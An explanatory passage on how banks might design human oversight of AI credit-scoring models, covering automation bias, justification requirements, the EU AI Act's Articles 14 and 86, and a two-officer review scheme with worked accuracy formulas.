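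A bank might ask officers for a written reason only when they override the model, since agreement seems to need no comment. A formula from *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) suggests why this could backfire. An officer can accept the model's answer or work through the case alone, which takes effort. If the officer wants the best result for the least effort, accepting is worthwhile when

P(model right) ≥ P(officer right) − effort / (gain from a right answer + loss from a wrong one)

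Suppose the officer would be right 85 per cent of the time and the model 80 per cent. A right answer gains the officer 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 point, and working through the file takes away 0.06 points. The threshold is 0.85 − 0.06/2 = 0.82, which is above the model's accuracy of 0.80, so the officer does the work. If the prospect of having to defend an override takes away another 0.08 points on average, the threshold drops to 0.85 − 0.14/2 = 0.78. The officer now accepts the model's answer, and accuracy falls from 85 to 80 per cent.

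Adding the effort of justification to the formula is an inference, but it fits the antibiotic trial, in which doctors prescribed less often when they had to give a reason only for prescribing. Requiring a reason whether officers agree or disagree with the model would balance the extra effort, unless those who agree can paste in the model's explanation. The bank could instead ask every officer for the strongest objection to the answer they chose.

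### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on certain high-risk systems significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful. The organisation using the system must explain the main elements of the decision and the system's role in it.

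According to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for such systems, including Article 14, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. High-risk systems built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028.

It is less clear when Article 86 takes effect. The amended *Article 113* applies the Act generally from 2 August 2026, and none of its exceptions mentions Article 86, so the right to an explanation appears to apply already. But the rules that classify credit-scoring systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. The high-risk rules will not cover a system on the market before then until its design changes significantly, although providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A borrower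 refused a loan today might therefore struggle to rely on Article 86. This is an inference from the dates, and a court could read them differently.

Neither article creates the kind of accountability that worked best in Tetlock's experiments. Article 14 applies before a decision takes effect and gives the overseer powers, but an officer can comply without expecting to justify anything to anyone. Those powers still matter, because people may not feel responsible for a decision they could not change. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on overseeing AI systems, people whose support system left them only one action felt less morally responsible when a crash followed.

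Article 86 provides an audience, but only after the decision, when the bank has a position to defend. The applicant's preferred answer is obvious, and most applicants know little about credit models. The duty belongs to the bank, so the officer who accepted the recommendation may never hear about the complaint. Officers who know that applicants can ask for reasons might take more care, but a bank that wants this effect will probably have to add its own duty.

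### A refused loan

Suppose someone applies for €10,000 to repair a roof. The model recommends refusal because the applicant missed two payments last spring. A letter at the back of the file shows that the applicant was in hospital at the time, but the model's reasons don't include the hospital stay.

The bank could have an officer read the file and record a decision before seeing the model's recommendation. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* supports this with a randomised experiment in which trainee teachers who judged a classroom scenario first were less likely to adopt misleading AI advice. Extending this result to loan officers is an inference.

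An officer who has recorded a decision also has something to defend. So instead of asking the same officer to reconsider, the bank could send disagreements to a second officer. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares this arrangement with showing people the AI's advice. If each officer is right with probability h, the model is right with probability m, and their errors are independent, the final decision is right with probability

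hm + h(1 − m)h + (1 − h)mh

The first term covers cases where the first officer and the model are both right. The other two cover cases where they disagree and the second officer picks the right side. If h is 0.80 and m is 0.85, the final decision is right 91.2 per cent of the time, and 29 files in 100 need a second officer. If the first officer saw the advice and made the final decision alone, accuracy would depend on how well that officer could tell good advice from bad. An officer who adopted 70 per cent of the advice that would correct a mistake, and 50 per cent of the advice that would introduce one, would be right 85.9 per cent of the time.

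The advantage disappears when the model is much better than the officers. With h at 0.70 and m at 0.97, the two-officer arrangement is right about 90 per cent of the time, so the bank would do better to follow the model. The advantage also shrinks if the officers and the model make the same mistakes, for example by overlooking letters at the back of the file. Before it chooses, the bank should use old applications to measure how accurate the officers and the model are and how often they make the same mistakes.

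In this case the first officer finds the letter and approves the loan, so the file goes to the second officer. The second officer should read the file before seeing the model's reasons, which could crowd out what the officer knows. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) reports this danger, and a study described in iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* found that written explanations made evaluators of new ideas especially likely to follow recommendations to reject, some of which were wrong. After the second officer has read the file, the bank could show the arguments for approving and for refusing the loan without saying which answer the model gave. No experiment described here tested that step.

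Somebody has to read the model's reasons, because they may reveal a fault that affects many applicants. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders using an AI system's predictions of default. When explanations showed that the system penalised women or non-white borrowers, participants were more likely to override it. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. The bank should therefore not let officers with such bonuses decide whether anyone reads the reasons. It could give the job to a reviewer with no stake in repayment, though this suggestion is an inference from Chan's result.

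Before opening the file, both officers should learn that they may have to justify their decision, whichever way it goes, to a reviewer whose opinion of the case they don't know. This follows from the experiments on people deciding without AI. The second officer could also draft the explanation to the applicant before deciding to refuse. If the letter has to give two missed payments as the reason and leave out the hospital stay, the officer might reconsider, though this too is untested.

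The flight experiment supports judging the officers on accuracy rather than speed. An officer can have high overall accuracy and still miss the model's mistakes, so the bank's test files should include 20 old applications where the model was wrong and 20 where it was right. The bank can then count separately how many mistakes the officer catches and how many good recommendations the officer overturns. Half of the 20 mistakes should be wrongful refusals, like the one for the roof. The bank can't identify these from its records, so experienced lenders will need to agree on the right answers beforehand.
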